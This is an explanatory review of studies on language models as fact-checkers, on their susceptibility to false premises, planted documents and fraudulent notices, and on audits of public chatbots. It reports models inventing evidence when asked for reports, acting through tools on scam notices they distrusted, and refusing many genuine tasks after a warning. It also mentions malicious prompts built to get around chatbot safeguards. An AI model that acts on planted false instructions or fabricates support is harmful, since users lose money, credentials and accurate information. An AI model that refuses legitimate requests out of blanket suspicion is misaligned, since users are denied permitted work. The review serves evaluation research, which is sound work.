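A model can also get part of its score without checking any facts. Sahitaj and colleagues trained ModernBERT-large, a classifier less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, on PolitiFact's ratings. Given only the wording of a claim and two labels to choose from, it was right 67% of the time, four points below Llama. A model that small can store few facts about subjects like Ohio's school budget, so it had probably learned which topics and phrasings PolitiFact tends to rate false. Adding the speaker's identity to the claim and its setting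 raised the classifier's accuracy by only one to three points.

### Other languages, and models that give no verdict

PolitiFact's claims are nearly all in English and about the United States. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, which 174 fact-checking organisations had rated. They kept only claims with a clear true or false rating, of which 59% were false. Most of their prompts were worded as an ordinary user might word them, such as "Is this true?", and were in the language of the claim. Two people sorted the answers into "true", "false" and "other", counting any answer that included "probably" as "other".

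Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of the claims, depending on the prompt, but only about 60% of those verdicts were right. Always answering "false" would have done nearly as well. GPT-4o was right in up to 89% of its definite verdicts but gave one on fewer than 40% of the claims. By a rough calculation from these figures, Llama-2 7B was wrong on about 35% of all the claims and GPT-4o on about 4%. The larger models were still more accurate when Qazi and colleagues compared only claims on which every model had given a verdict, so their lead did not come only from skipping hard claims.

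Qazi and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The analogy is loose because they measure confidence by how often a model gives a verdict, which depends on the answering style its company trained into it as well as on its knowledge. The pattern also doesn't always follow model size. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview gave a verdict on 72% of the claims and was right in 84% of those cases. It cost $88.75 per thousand claims at late-2024 prices, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than ten cents for the smallest models.

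Definite verdicts were at most about four points less accurate in Portuguese and Hindi than in English. Accuracy varied more with the region a claim was about. Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims about richer countries with 1,000 about Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each set. Five of the models were 6 to 12 points less accurate on the second set. GPT-4o was about 4 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance, but it and the other large models gave definite verdicts 22 to 28 points less often on that set.

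Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found a similar trade-off in a larger collection of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Models answered "true", "false" or "no verdict", and the published accuracies cover only the claims they answered with "true" or "false". The middle columns show shares of all claims, calculated from those accuracies and the "no verdict" rates.

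| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53% | 34% | 30% | 37% |

GPT-4o has the highest accuracy and the fewest errors, but it gives fewer verdicts than GPT-3.5, which gets the most right answers. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than none. GPT-4o is probably the better choice for a newspaper about to print a correction, but someone using it to sort thousands of posts for human review would be left with many unsorted.

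The 8B Llama's win over the 70B one here is odd, since the larger model was well ahead in Sahitaj and colleagues' tests. A possible explanation is that Saju and colleagues counted "partly false" and "misleading" claims as false, and that fact-checkers' archives already contain far more false claims than true ones. Of the 137,393 clear-cut claims that Qazi and colleagues collected before balancing their sample, 91% were false. A model that leans towards "true" has low accuracy on such a collection. Saju and colleagues also adjusted the prompt for each model, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

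Saju and colleagues found that all five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o was right on 65% of the factual claims and 79% of the opinions; Mixtral was right on 43% and 61%. For GPT-3.5, the gap remained in a regression that also included the claim's age, language and rating. However, GPT-3.5 sorted the claims and labelled 60% of them opinions, a high share given that fact-checkers choose claims that can be checked. Many of these "opinions" are probably checkable assertions in opinionated language. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models respond more to tone and plausibility than to the facts, which would fit the ModernBERT classifier's good results.

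Accuracy also varied by topic, with GPT-3.5 wrong on 37% of claims about the economy and environment but 22% of those about health and pandemics. In *Fact-checking with Generative AI*, Kuznetsova, Vitulano and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 16,513 statements that journalists had checked. ChatGPT 4 and Gemini were more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two large Llama models, though Kuznetsova and colleagues call the overall performance modest. The models were better at identifying false statements than other statements, especially on COVID-19, American political controversies and social issues.

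Kuznetsova and colleagues suggest that guardrails, the safeguards companies add for sensitive subjects, may be responsible. If so, the guardrails may have helped the models tell true statements from false ones on these subjects, or may only have made them more likely to answer "false", even when a statement is true.

### Current models compared with one another

All of these results except AlDahoul and Zaki's come from models released by March 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026) tested five leading newer models and found that they disagreed on 67% of 1,000 claims. Users had submitted the claims to Lenz, a fact-checking platform, which rewrote them as neutral sentences. Jordanov is the platform's chief executive and so has a commercial interest in showing that one chatbot is not enough. No person rated the claims for the study, so it measures agreement between the models rather than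 their accuracy.

The 67% includes every claim on which the five models did not all choose the same one of four labels, even if four answered "True" and one "Mostly True". It also depends on the number of models, since five have more chances to differ than two. On average across the ten possible pairs, two models disagreed on about 40% of the claims. One pair was Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search, which gave different labels on 25%.

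A version by Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (August 2026), also called *Beyond Benchmarks*, used newer models, fresh claims and five labels instead of four.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with search, Sonar Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research, Grok 4.5 |
| Web search | Two of the five | All five |
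| At least one model differed | 67% | 63% |
| Labels two or more steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| One model "True", another "False" | 21% | 3% |

Flat contradictions became much rarer, although the headline figure barely changed. Search is a likely reason, because in May three of the five models had to judge claims submitted since February 2026 from memory. But the researchers also began defining the labels and asking for reasoning before the verdict, so the improvement can't be confidently credited to search or to better models. Claude Opus 4.8 also replaced Claude Fable 5 on 145 of the August claims, for which Fable 5 returned no valid answer.

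Although the claims have no answer key, the disagreements set an upper limit on the models' accuracy. If each claim has exactly one right label, the models that gave the most popular label can all be right, and everyone else must be wrong. In August, one model dissented on 246 claims and two dissented on 274. On another 112 no label had a majority, so at least three models were wrong. That makes at least

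246 × 1 + 274 × 2 + 112 × 3 = 1,130

wrong answers out of 4,985. The five models' average accuracy on exact labels was therefore 77% at most. It may have been well below that, since models can share a mistake.

The models reported a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of their answers, so a single model's confidence is of limited use as a warning. The five models' scores were more informative together. The models' labels were two or more steps apart on 3% of the 451 claims where every model reported at least 9, and on 54% of the claims where at least one model reported 6 or less.

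### Memorised verdicts, new claims and disputed ratings

PolitiFact's ratings are online, and companies train their models on large parts of the web, so a model may repeat a verdict from its training data instead of working one out. Jordanov gives this as a reason for not using well-known collections of checked claims. In DeVerna and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the ratings, so it can't have memorised a large share of them. But a model could retain the gist of an article, such as that a rumour is baseless, without the exact rating. This would help it most in tests with only two labels, and newer models may retain more.

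One check is to compare a model's accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff. Qazi and colleagues assembled 2,112 claims dated after the latest cutoff among their models, half of them true. When the models gave definite verdicts, they were less accurate on these claims than on older ones, though performance was broadly similar. Saju and colleagues found the reverse, with GPT-4o scoring 73% on older claims and 80% on newer ones, and GPT-3.5 scoring 66% and 80%.

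The balanced sample is the better guide. Saju and colleagues took claims up to 2020 from one collection and later claims from another, so the mix of languages, topics and ratings may also differ between the two periods. If more of the newer claims were false, a model that tends to answer "false" would have scored higher on them without being any better at telling true claims from false ones. Recent claims are also not always new, because new posts often repeat old rumours.

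Web search can supply recent facts, but there may be no fact-check to find in the first hours after a false claim appears. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false claims while they were circulating and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the chatbots said that an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. In some cases the chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own article, so those cases would have counted as successes in a test run a month after the event.

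Even a perfect judge might not match every rating, because people who check the same claim can reach different conclusions. Jordanov cites a kappa of 0.62 between annotators in AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real-world claims. If they would agree on 40% of claims by chance, this kappa means they actually agreed on about 77%. Wang's agreement with PolitiFact was higher, but he was rereading the site's own reports, which is easier than checking the claims from scratch.

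On a six-point scale, the choice between "Half True" and "Mostly False" often depends on how much weight an editor gives to missing context. A model whose rating differs from the editor's by one step may have weighed the same facts differently. Qazi and colleagues avoided most such cases by keeping only clear-cut ratings, but this also removed many of the claims people most want help with. Even if fact-checkers agree closely, they could all share a political leaning.

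## Experiments that put false information in front of a model

In fact-checking tests, researchers ask a model whether a claim is true. In everyday use, a false claim more often reaches a chatbot as part of a larger request, such as a question that assumes the claim is true, a document to summarise or a task to carry out. Susceptibility is how often a model accepts, repeats or acts on such claims. A model can be highly susceptible even to claims it rejects when asked about them directly.

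### Why a model can reject a claim and still use it

One example of a false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile (it stands to the west). A model asked "Is the Great Sphinx east of the Nile?" only has to judge the claim. Experiments can also present the same claim in three other ways.

| Route | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Premise | Why did the Egyptians build the Great Sphinx east of the Nile? |
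| Document | Here is an article about Giza [it puts the Sphinx on the east bank]. On which side of the Nile is the Sphinx? |
| Instruction | Write a report confirming that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile. |

None of these prompts includes an instruction to check whether the information is true. Post-training rewards a model for doing what the user wants, and accepting the information in a prompt is often right. People who supply a document usually want answers from that document, which may be newer than anything in the training data. So a model that uses a false claim may still have recognised that it was false.

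Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found signs of this in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They put false facts in a marked section of the prompt and set tasks that depended on them. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" also appeared far more often in a readout of its internal activations than when the prompt contained no false fact. An answer that begins "According to the information provided" at least gives the reader some warning, but many scoring schemes would count it as plain acceptance.

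### Premises and writing requests

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) put about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five kinds of prompt. The first asks neutrally whether the claim is true, the second expresses a tentative belief in it, and the third calls it widely accepted and asks for more evidence. The fourth asks for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demands a report confirming it. The table shows how often each model, with reasoning switched on, disputed the false claims.

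| Model | Neutral question | Tentative belief | Stated as fact | Article requested | Report demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 69% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% | 71% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 71% | 68% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 71% | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 78% | 75% | 68% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 59% |

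Scores are modest even under the neutral prompt, probably because most of the claims come from a game that rewarded players for inventing deceptive ones. Every model disputed fewer false claims as the prompt became more insistent, except that GPT-5 Mini recovered slightly under the most insistent prompt.

Accuracy on true claims moved the other way. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 80% of them after a neutral question and 91% after a demand for a report. Applying the formulas for discernment and the response criterion to its results gives a d′ of 1.8 for the neutral question and 1.6 for the demand, while c moves from −0.1 to +0.6. Most of the change therefore comes from the model agreeing more readily with whatever the prompt asserts. GPT-OSS 20B also lost most of its discernment, which fell from 1.2 to 0.3. These figures are rough because the calculation counts a non-committal answer as wrong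 for both true and false claims.

Reasoning helped a little, raising overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. When a demand contained a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro disputed it 59% of the time with reasoning and 45% without. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43%, it had left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always when the prompt had asked for an article or report.

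*When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with medical requests about drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. A prompt might ask for a leaflet telling patients to give up Tylenol and take acetaminophen, which is the same drug. Here too, models did not reliably refuse, even when they knew enough to spot the flaw. Other researchers have written false premises about German political parties, and auditors of public chatbots have used similarly leading prompts.

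### False documents

MisBench, a collection that Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tests the document route on a large scale. It starts from 431,113 facts, most of them single links in Wikidata, a public database, such as a person and a birthplace. The rest combine two links. The researchers falsified each fact in three ways:

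- A factual conflict replaces the answer with another of the same type, such as a different city.
- A temporal conflict also adds dates, all of them in the future.
- A semantic conflict also gives the subject a new description, as if the text were about somebody else with the same name.

Llama 3 70B then wrote a text of about 500 words for each version and restyled it as a Wikipedia entry, news report, science reference, blog post, technical text or confident assertion. That makes 18 false texts per fact. The paper reports 10,346,712 pieces of misinformation, but that total counts 24 texts per fact, including the 6 correct ones. About 7.8 million are false.

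Peng and colleagues first asked models whether a passage was misinformation. They grouped the facts by whether the model had answered them correctly when given no text. The figures below are for single-link factual conflicts.

| Model | Flagged when it knew the fact | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 60% |
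| Qwen2.5 72B | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 35% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 9% |

Models did better when they knew the relevant fact, but by less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can also detect misinformation from inconsistencies in the text. But every passage behind these scores was false, so a model that called everything misinformation would score 100%. One 3B model scored five times as high as the 7B model of the same family, which more likely reflects a greater readiness to answer "misinformation" than a greater ability to spot falsehoods. The future dates in the temporal-conflict passages may also partly explain the scores of up to 99% on them.

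The researchers then gave models one false text and a multiple-choice question about a fact the models knew. The models chose their own correct answer over the text's false one less than 20% of the time, and larger models were not clearly better at resisting factual and semantic conflicts. This is a harsh measure of gullibility, since a passage followed by a question looks like a reading test. But it is a fair measure of what happens when a search tool gives a chatbot a false page and the chatbot treats it as its source.

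Style had an effect too. Texts written like a Wikipedia entry or a science reference misled models most about single-link facts, while news reports and confident assertions misled them most about two-link facts. Peng and colleagues rescaled these results to bring out the differences, so the results show how the styles rank but not how much style matters.

Models did much better when they saw a correct and a false text side by side, generally preferring the correct one. Larger models preferred it more strongly. These were again questions the models could already answer, so the pairs tested whether a model would recognise the text that agreed with it. Peng and colleagues used this result to design a remedy in which the model looks up the subject on Wikipedia, writes its own account and compares that account with the passage it was given. With this remedy, Llama 3 8B flagged 71% of the single-link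 factual conflicts, up from 18%. The test included no true passages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better separating true from false and how much from flagging more passages overall.

Web searches usually return several documents, so a model can compare them. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), six frontier models could search a small artificial internet freely. One plausible false article at the top of the results made their accuracy collapse, although true articles were available, and the models hardly searched any further. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested seven systems that search the web and write long reports. A single misleading document raised the average rate of false conclusions from 0% to 54.7%. The test used only documents that other models had consistently classified as misleading when asked, so the research systems often failed to act on a problem that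 models can detect.

### False medical advice

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published the largest medical test of this kind in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. It covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement, though Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and over a million prompts. The researchers tested the models on three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, health myths from internet forums, and short clinical scenarios written for the study. In the basic prompt, they asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information.

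In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that models missed the false claim in nearly a third of basic prompts, averaged over models and texts. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for posts from the forum Reddit. He takes this to mean that models trust doctors more than social media. That may be true, but the two sets also contained different claims. One discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, a mild suggestion in a long and otherwise accurate record. The forum posts were well-known rumours, including one about the medical use of garlic in the rectum. Isolating the effect of the source would require putting the same claim in both settings.

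The prompts that varied the wording around a claim make a cleaner comparison. Adding that many people supported the claim cut acceptance by almost 20 points. Adding confirmation from an experienced senior clinician raised acceptance, as did adding a warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences. Models may have learned that "many people say" often introduces a rumour.

In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, Dennstädt calls GPT-4o the most robust model because it accepted only 10.6% of the false claims and recognised 89.7% of the faulty arguments. A mid-sized model accepted even fewer false claims, while Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. MediPhi, a model trained for medicine, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer in almost every case. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable values) accepted more than 45% on average, and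 those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Some specialised medical models did worse than general ones. The study measured only acceptance of false claims and recognition of faulty arguments, so a model that also flagged sound advice would not have scored worse on the first measure.

### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

When a model can use software tools, false information may lead it to do harm directly rather than only mislead a reader. For *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a genuine one. Of the false notices, 79 were attempts to obtain a password or a payment, and 117 gave wrong information about schedules, places or procedures. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked for the action the notice called for, and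 the model could use simulated tools to submit a web form, make a payment, send a message or change a calendar. *Beyond Belief* counted an action as harmful if the model issued an essentially complete command containing the harmful details.

| Model | False notices acted on, no rating | After rating | After a rating of 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
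| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

Kanaan and colleagues treat a credibility rating of 3 or lower as distrust. Models still acted on 27–99% of the notices they distrusted. Being asked for a rating made them more careful. Without that question, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, and by 27 points for password and payment notices. Nobody asks for a rating in normal use, so a test that asks for one first will make a model look safer than it is.

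The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of notice. After rating the notices, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out none of the password and payment requests but 48% of the scheduling and procedural ones, to which it had given an average credibility of 1.7. The four open-weight models acted on 93–99% of the scheduling and procedural notices, and their ratings did not predict which ones. A false notice that a meeting has moved looks just like a true one, and the model could not check it, so acting on it at the user's request is a weaker sign of susceptibility than sending a stranger a one-time code. But Llama 3.1 8B also acted on 48% of the password and payment notices, Gemma 2 9B on 65% and Qwen3 14B on 99%.

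Two further experiments suggest that the user's request is a major cause of the harmful actions. In one, the user forwarded the message with the necessary details and left the decision to the model. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and for Gemini they fell from 28% to 1%. Legitimate actions fell about as much. In the other, the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent capitals and other signs of a scam. The average rating dropped by about one point, but harmful actions dropped by only five percentage points. The models behaved much the same with real material (104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages). The researchers ignored any caution a model gave alongside its action when scoring, so some "harmful" responses may have included a warning that the notice looked suspicious.

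### What a warning costs

Kanaan and colleagues tried warning the models with a 44-word message placed before the notice. The message described common frauds, and its ending included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also stopped models from doing legitimate tasks. Two longer messages that also showed and refuted examples of misinformation did no better at reducing harmful actions.

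| Model | False notices acted on, without → with warning | Genuine notices acted on, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

Signal detection theory can separate better discernment from general suspicion here. Count it as a hit when the model does not act on a false notice, and as a false alarm when it does not carry out a genuine one. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the results are:

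| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 71% | 93% |
| False alarms | 11% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| Discernment, d′ | 1.78 | 1.43 |
| Response criterion, c | +0.34 | −0.76 |

The warning made Gemini more likely to refuse both false and genuine notices, but no better at telling them apart. Its response bias, c, moved by 1.1 towards refusal, while its discernment, d′, fell slightly. That fall is small enough to be chance, but d′ also fell for Llama 3.1 8B (1.1 to 0.7) and Gemma 2 27B (1.7 to 1.4). In their credibility ratings, however, all five models separated false notices from genuine ones better after the warning, so measuring only the ratings would have made the warning look successful.

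Gemini had already refused every password and payment request before the warning, which described that kind of fraud. All the harm the warning prevented therefore came from false schedules and procedures. If one notice in 20 were false, the warning would prevent 11 harmful actions and about 390 legitimate ones per 1,000 notices. Gemini had no tool for looking things up, so its caution mostly meant doing nothing. With such a tool, it might have followed the advice to verify.

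*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for making models challenge the assumptions in a question. It found the same trade-off: the methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. The weak point was the fact-checking step. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without outside evidence rejected 93% of false premises but also 67% of true ones. On simple questions built from Wikidata, with web search, it rejected 94% of false premises and 24% of true ones, which suggests that lack of information caused part of the wrongful rejections. When Wang and colleagues weighted the results by how often real users ask questions with false premises, simply answering the question performed best.

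Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, looks more promising than a warning. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on the real attacks. The share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B acted on fell from 78% to 27%, while its rate of legitimate actions only slipped from 98% to 97%. Its d′ rose from 1.2 to 2.4. Gemma 2 9B's d′ rose from 0.8 to 2.0, but its rate of legitimate actions fell from 98% to 84%.

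Those figures are for conversations that began with the rating question. Without it, the trained Llama still acted on 71% of the attacks, and its results varied so much between three training runs that the benefit over a comparison model is uncertain. The comparison model had trained only on carrying out the requests in genuine notices, which made it more likely to act on attacks than before training. It acted on 97–98% of them.

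### Training on claims marked as false

Models can also learn false claims during training, and labelling the claims as false may not prevent this. The 2026 paper *Negation Neglect* reported that models fine-tuned on claims marked as false still came to treat them as true. In informal follow-up experiments, gabeorosan, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, found that plainly stating that a training document was false had little effect. Attributing the document to a known author of fiction, or having a credible expert reject it, significantly reduced the model's acceptance of the claims. The suggested explanation is that training data contains many novels and expert rebuttals but few documents that are simply labelled false.

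A model trained to repeat a false claim may still retain the true one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared training models with instructions to assert a false claim with training them on descriptions of a world where the claim was true. All the resulting models asserted the false claim, but they differed in how strongly the true one still outweighed it internally. Training can also change how a model treats its prompt. After Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about some 10,000 invented facts, the model presented new false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge in 86% of simple questions, up from 9% before.

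### Ordinary use and differences between models

These rates don't measure how often chatbots mislead their users. Researchers choose how much of the material is false, from half in the tests with notices to all of it in MisBench's detection test, and models wrote many of the false texts. Wang and colleagues found that about 13 of 100 real questions to chatbots contained a false premise, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Kanaan and colleagues estimate that only 2% of the false claims in a fact-checking archive include a call to action. Most of the experiments also end after one exchange or task, whereas a real user might add context or object to the answer.

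Larger models were usually less susceptible to false information, both in the medical study and within MisBench's Llama family, but there were large exceptions. Qwen2.5 3B flagged more factual conflicts than the 72B version, and Qwen3 14B acted on nearly every false notice while two smaller models resisted more. GPT-4o did best in MisBench and was the most robust overall in the medical study, both of which asked models to look for errors. Gemini models did well with false premises and notices, but Gemini 3.6 Flash also left more genuine requests undone than the other four models, even before the warning.

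A model that resists false information presented in one way may not resist it when it is presented in another. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B and 32B disputed more than half of the false claims they were told to confirm in a report, a much larger share than GPT-OSS 20B did. Qwen3 14B, from the same family, distrusted many of the false notices but still acted on 99% of the ones it distrusted. Many of the models tested are old. Those in MisBench date from 2024, and only one of the five in *Beyond Belief*, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was released in 2026, so the size of these effects in the newest models is largely unmeasured.

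## Audits of public chatbots

Laboratory tests usually put questions to a fixed version of a model, with web search off or under the researchers' control. An audit tests the chatbot that the public uses, including its search tool, its safety rules and any hidden instructions from the company. It can catch failures that a test of the model alone would miss, such as relying on an unreliable website. But auditors can rarely tell which part of the product caused an error, and nobody can repeat an audit exactly, because companies keep changing their chatbots and the web changes daily. Many audits also use a small set of claims chosen because they are false or troublesome, so their error rates don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user.

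### NewsGuard's August 2025 audit

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a catalogue of false claims spreading online and regularly tests leading chatbots on some of them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds of prompt NewsGuard uses. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt is meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The claims concern politics, health, international affairs and companies.

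In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard also published scores for individual chatbots for the first time, and The Decoder lists eight of them. Each is a multiple of 1/30, which is consistent with ten claims and three prompts per claim. The figure below for Grok and You.com is inferred for the pair from the overall average.

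| Chatbot | False answers out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection's Pi | 17 | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 47% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 40% |
| Meta AI | 12 | 40% |
| Copilot | 11 | 37% |
| Mistral's Le Chat | 11 | 37% |
| Grok and You.com | about 10 each, on average | about 33% |
| Gemini | 5 | 17% |
| Claude | 3 | 10% |

With only 30 answers from each chatbot, Claude's underlying rate could be from about 3% to 26%, and ChatGPT's from 25% to 58%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because a chatbot that gets a claim wrong under one prompt is likely to get it wrong under the others. The audit is decent evidence that Claude did better than Pi and Perplexity, but it can't show how the chatbots in the middle rank.

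Several chatbots can also fail on the same claim. NewsGuard asked whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had invented the story, yet six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated it as fact. One or two claims like this can noticeably raise the industry's average failure rate.

Some critics object that leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users include people looking for confirmation and propagandists looking for material. That justifies testing such prompts, but averaging their results with those from neutral prompts gives a rate that doesn't describe any particular kind of user. The audit also tests only false claims, so, like MisBench's detection test, it can't measure how well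 chatbots tell true claims from false ones.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to its press release (NewsGuard, 2025), customers use its data to fine-tune AI models and build safeguards for them, so alarming results serve as advertising for its product. It does offer its prompts and examples to researchers who want to check the findings.

### Fewer refusals and more web search

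NewsGuard's headline finding was that the rate of false answers had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. The table adds July results from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots rather than the ten in the August 2025 audit. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
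| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers given | 26% | 21% | 35% |

Between the two Augusts, the chatbots' refusals fell from 31% to zero, while debunking rose by 14 points and false answers by 17. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which also counts refusals as failures, improved from 49% to 35%. This rate can reasonably improve while false answers increase, because a refusal leaves a user uninformed, while a false answer may misinform them.

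The doubling also depends on which months are compared. In July 2025, when refusals had already nearly disappeared, the chatbots repeated false claims about as often as in August 2024 and debunked far more of them. NewsGuard tests claims that are spreading at the time, so a month with harder claims can make the chatbots look worse even if they haven't changed. Showing a trend would require many months of data, or testing old and new versions on the same claims.

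NewsGuard blames web search for much of the increase. Chatbots that once cited a training cutoff now look up the rumour and may find websites created to spread it. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. Blocking such sites may not be enough. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting the network directly in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

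This explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't test it by running the same chatbots with search switched off. Perplexity was a search product from the start, so the arrival of search can't explain why it went from no false answers in August 2024 to 14 in 30 a year later. Euronews (2025) notes that NewsGuard's report offers little explanation for this decline.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots still declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so the 53% includes refusals as well as answers that repeated propaganda.

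### State propaganda in 2026

NPR, the US public radio network, worked with NewsGuard in August 2026 on a test more favourable to chatbots, using Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than both search engines and the AI summaries that appear above search results. The comparison with search engines, which NewsGuard's 2025 audit lacked, is useful because someone who gives up a chatbot will probably use a search engine instead.

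The two audits aren't comparable enough to show that chatbots improved. The 2025 audit also covered claims about health and companies, and its average included malicious prompts. Propaganda from known state campaigns may be easier to recognise than a new rumour, or harder if the campaigns have filled the search results with it. Chatbots that "mostly debunked" the claims could also still have a substantial error rate. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) found that 11 leading tools repeated ten pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez used what they call typical user prompts, so their results should be compared with the 2025 rate for ordinary prompts alone, which was probably below 35%.

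### Questions about the same day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on real news stories, rather than the false ones used in NewsGuard's audits. The mostly Stanford-based team collected each day's top stories from six BBC services for 14 days in February 2026. They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn the stories into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered every question with web search on, giving 12,600 answers. The researchers used the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave somewhat differently from the consumer apps.

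For four of the chatbots, the audit also altered a fact in some of the English questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", as the correct response.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on altered questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
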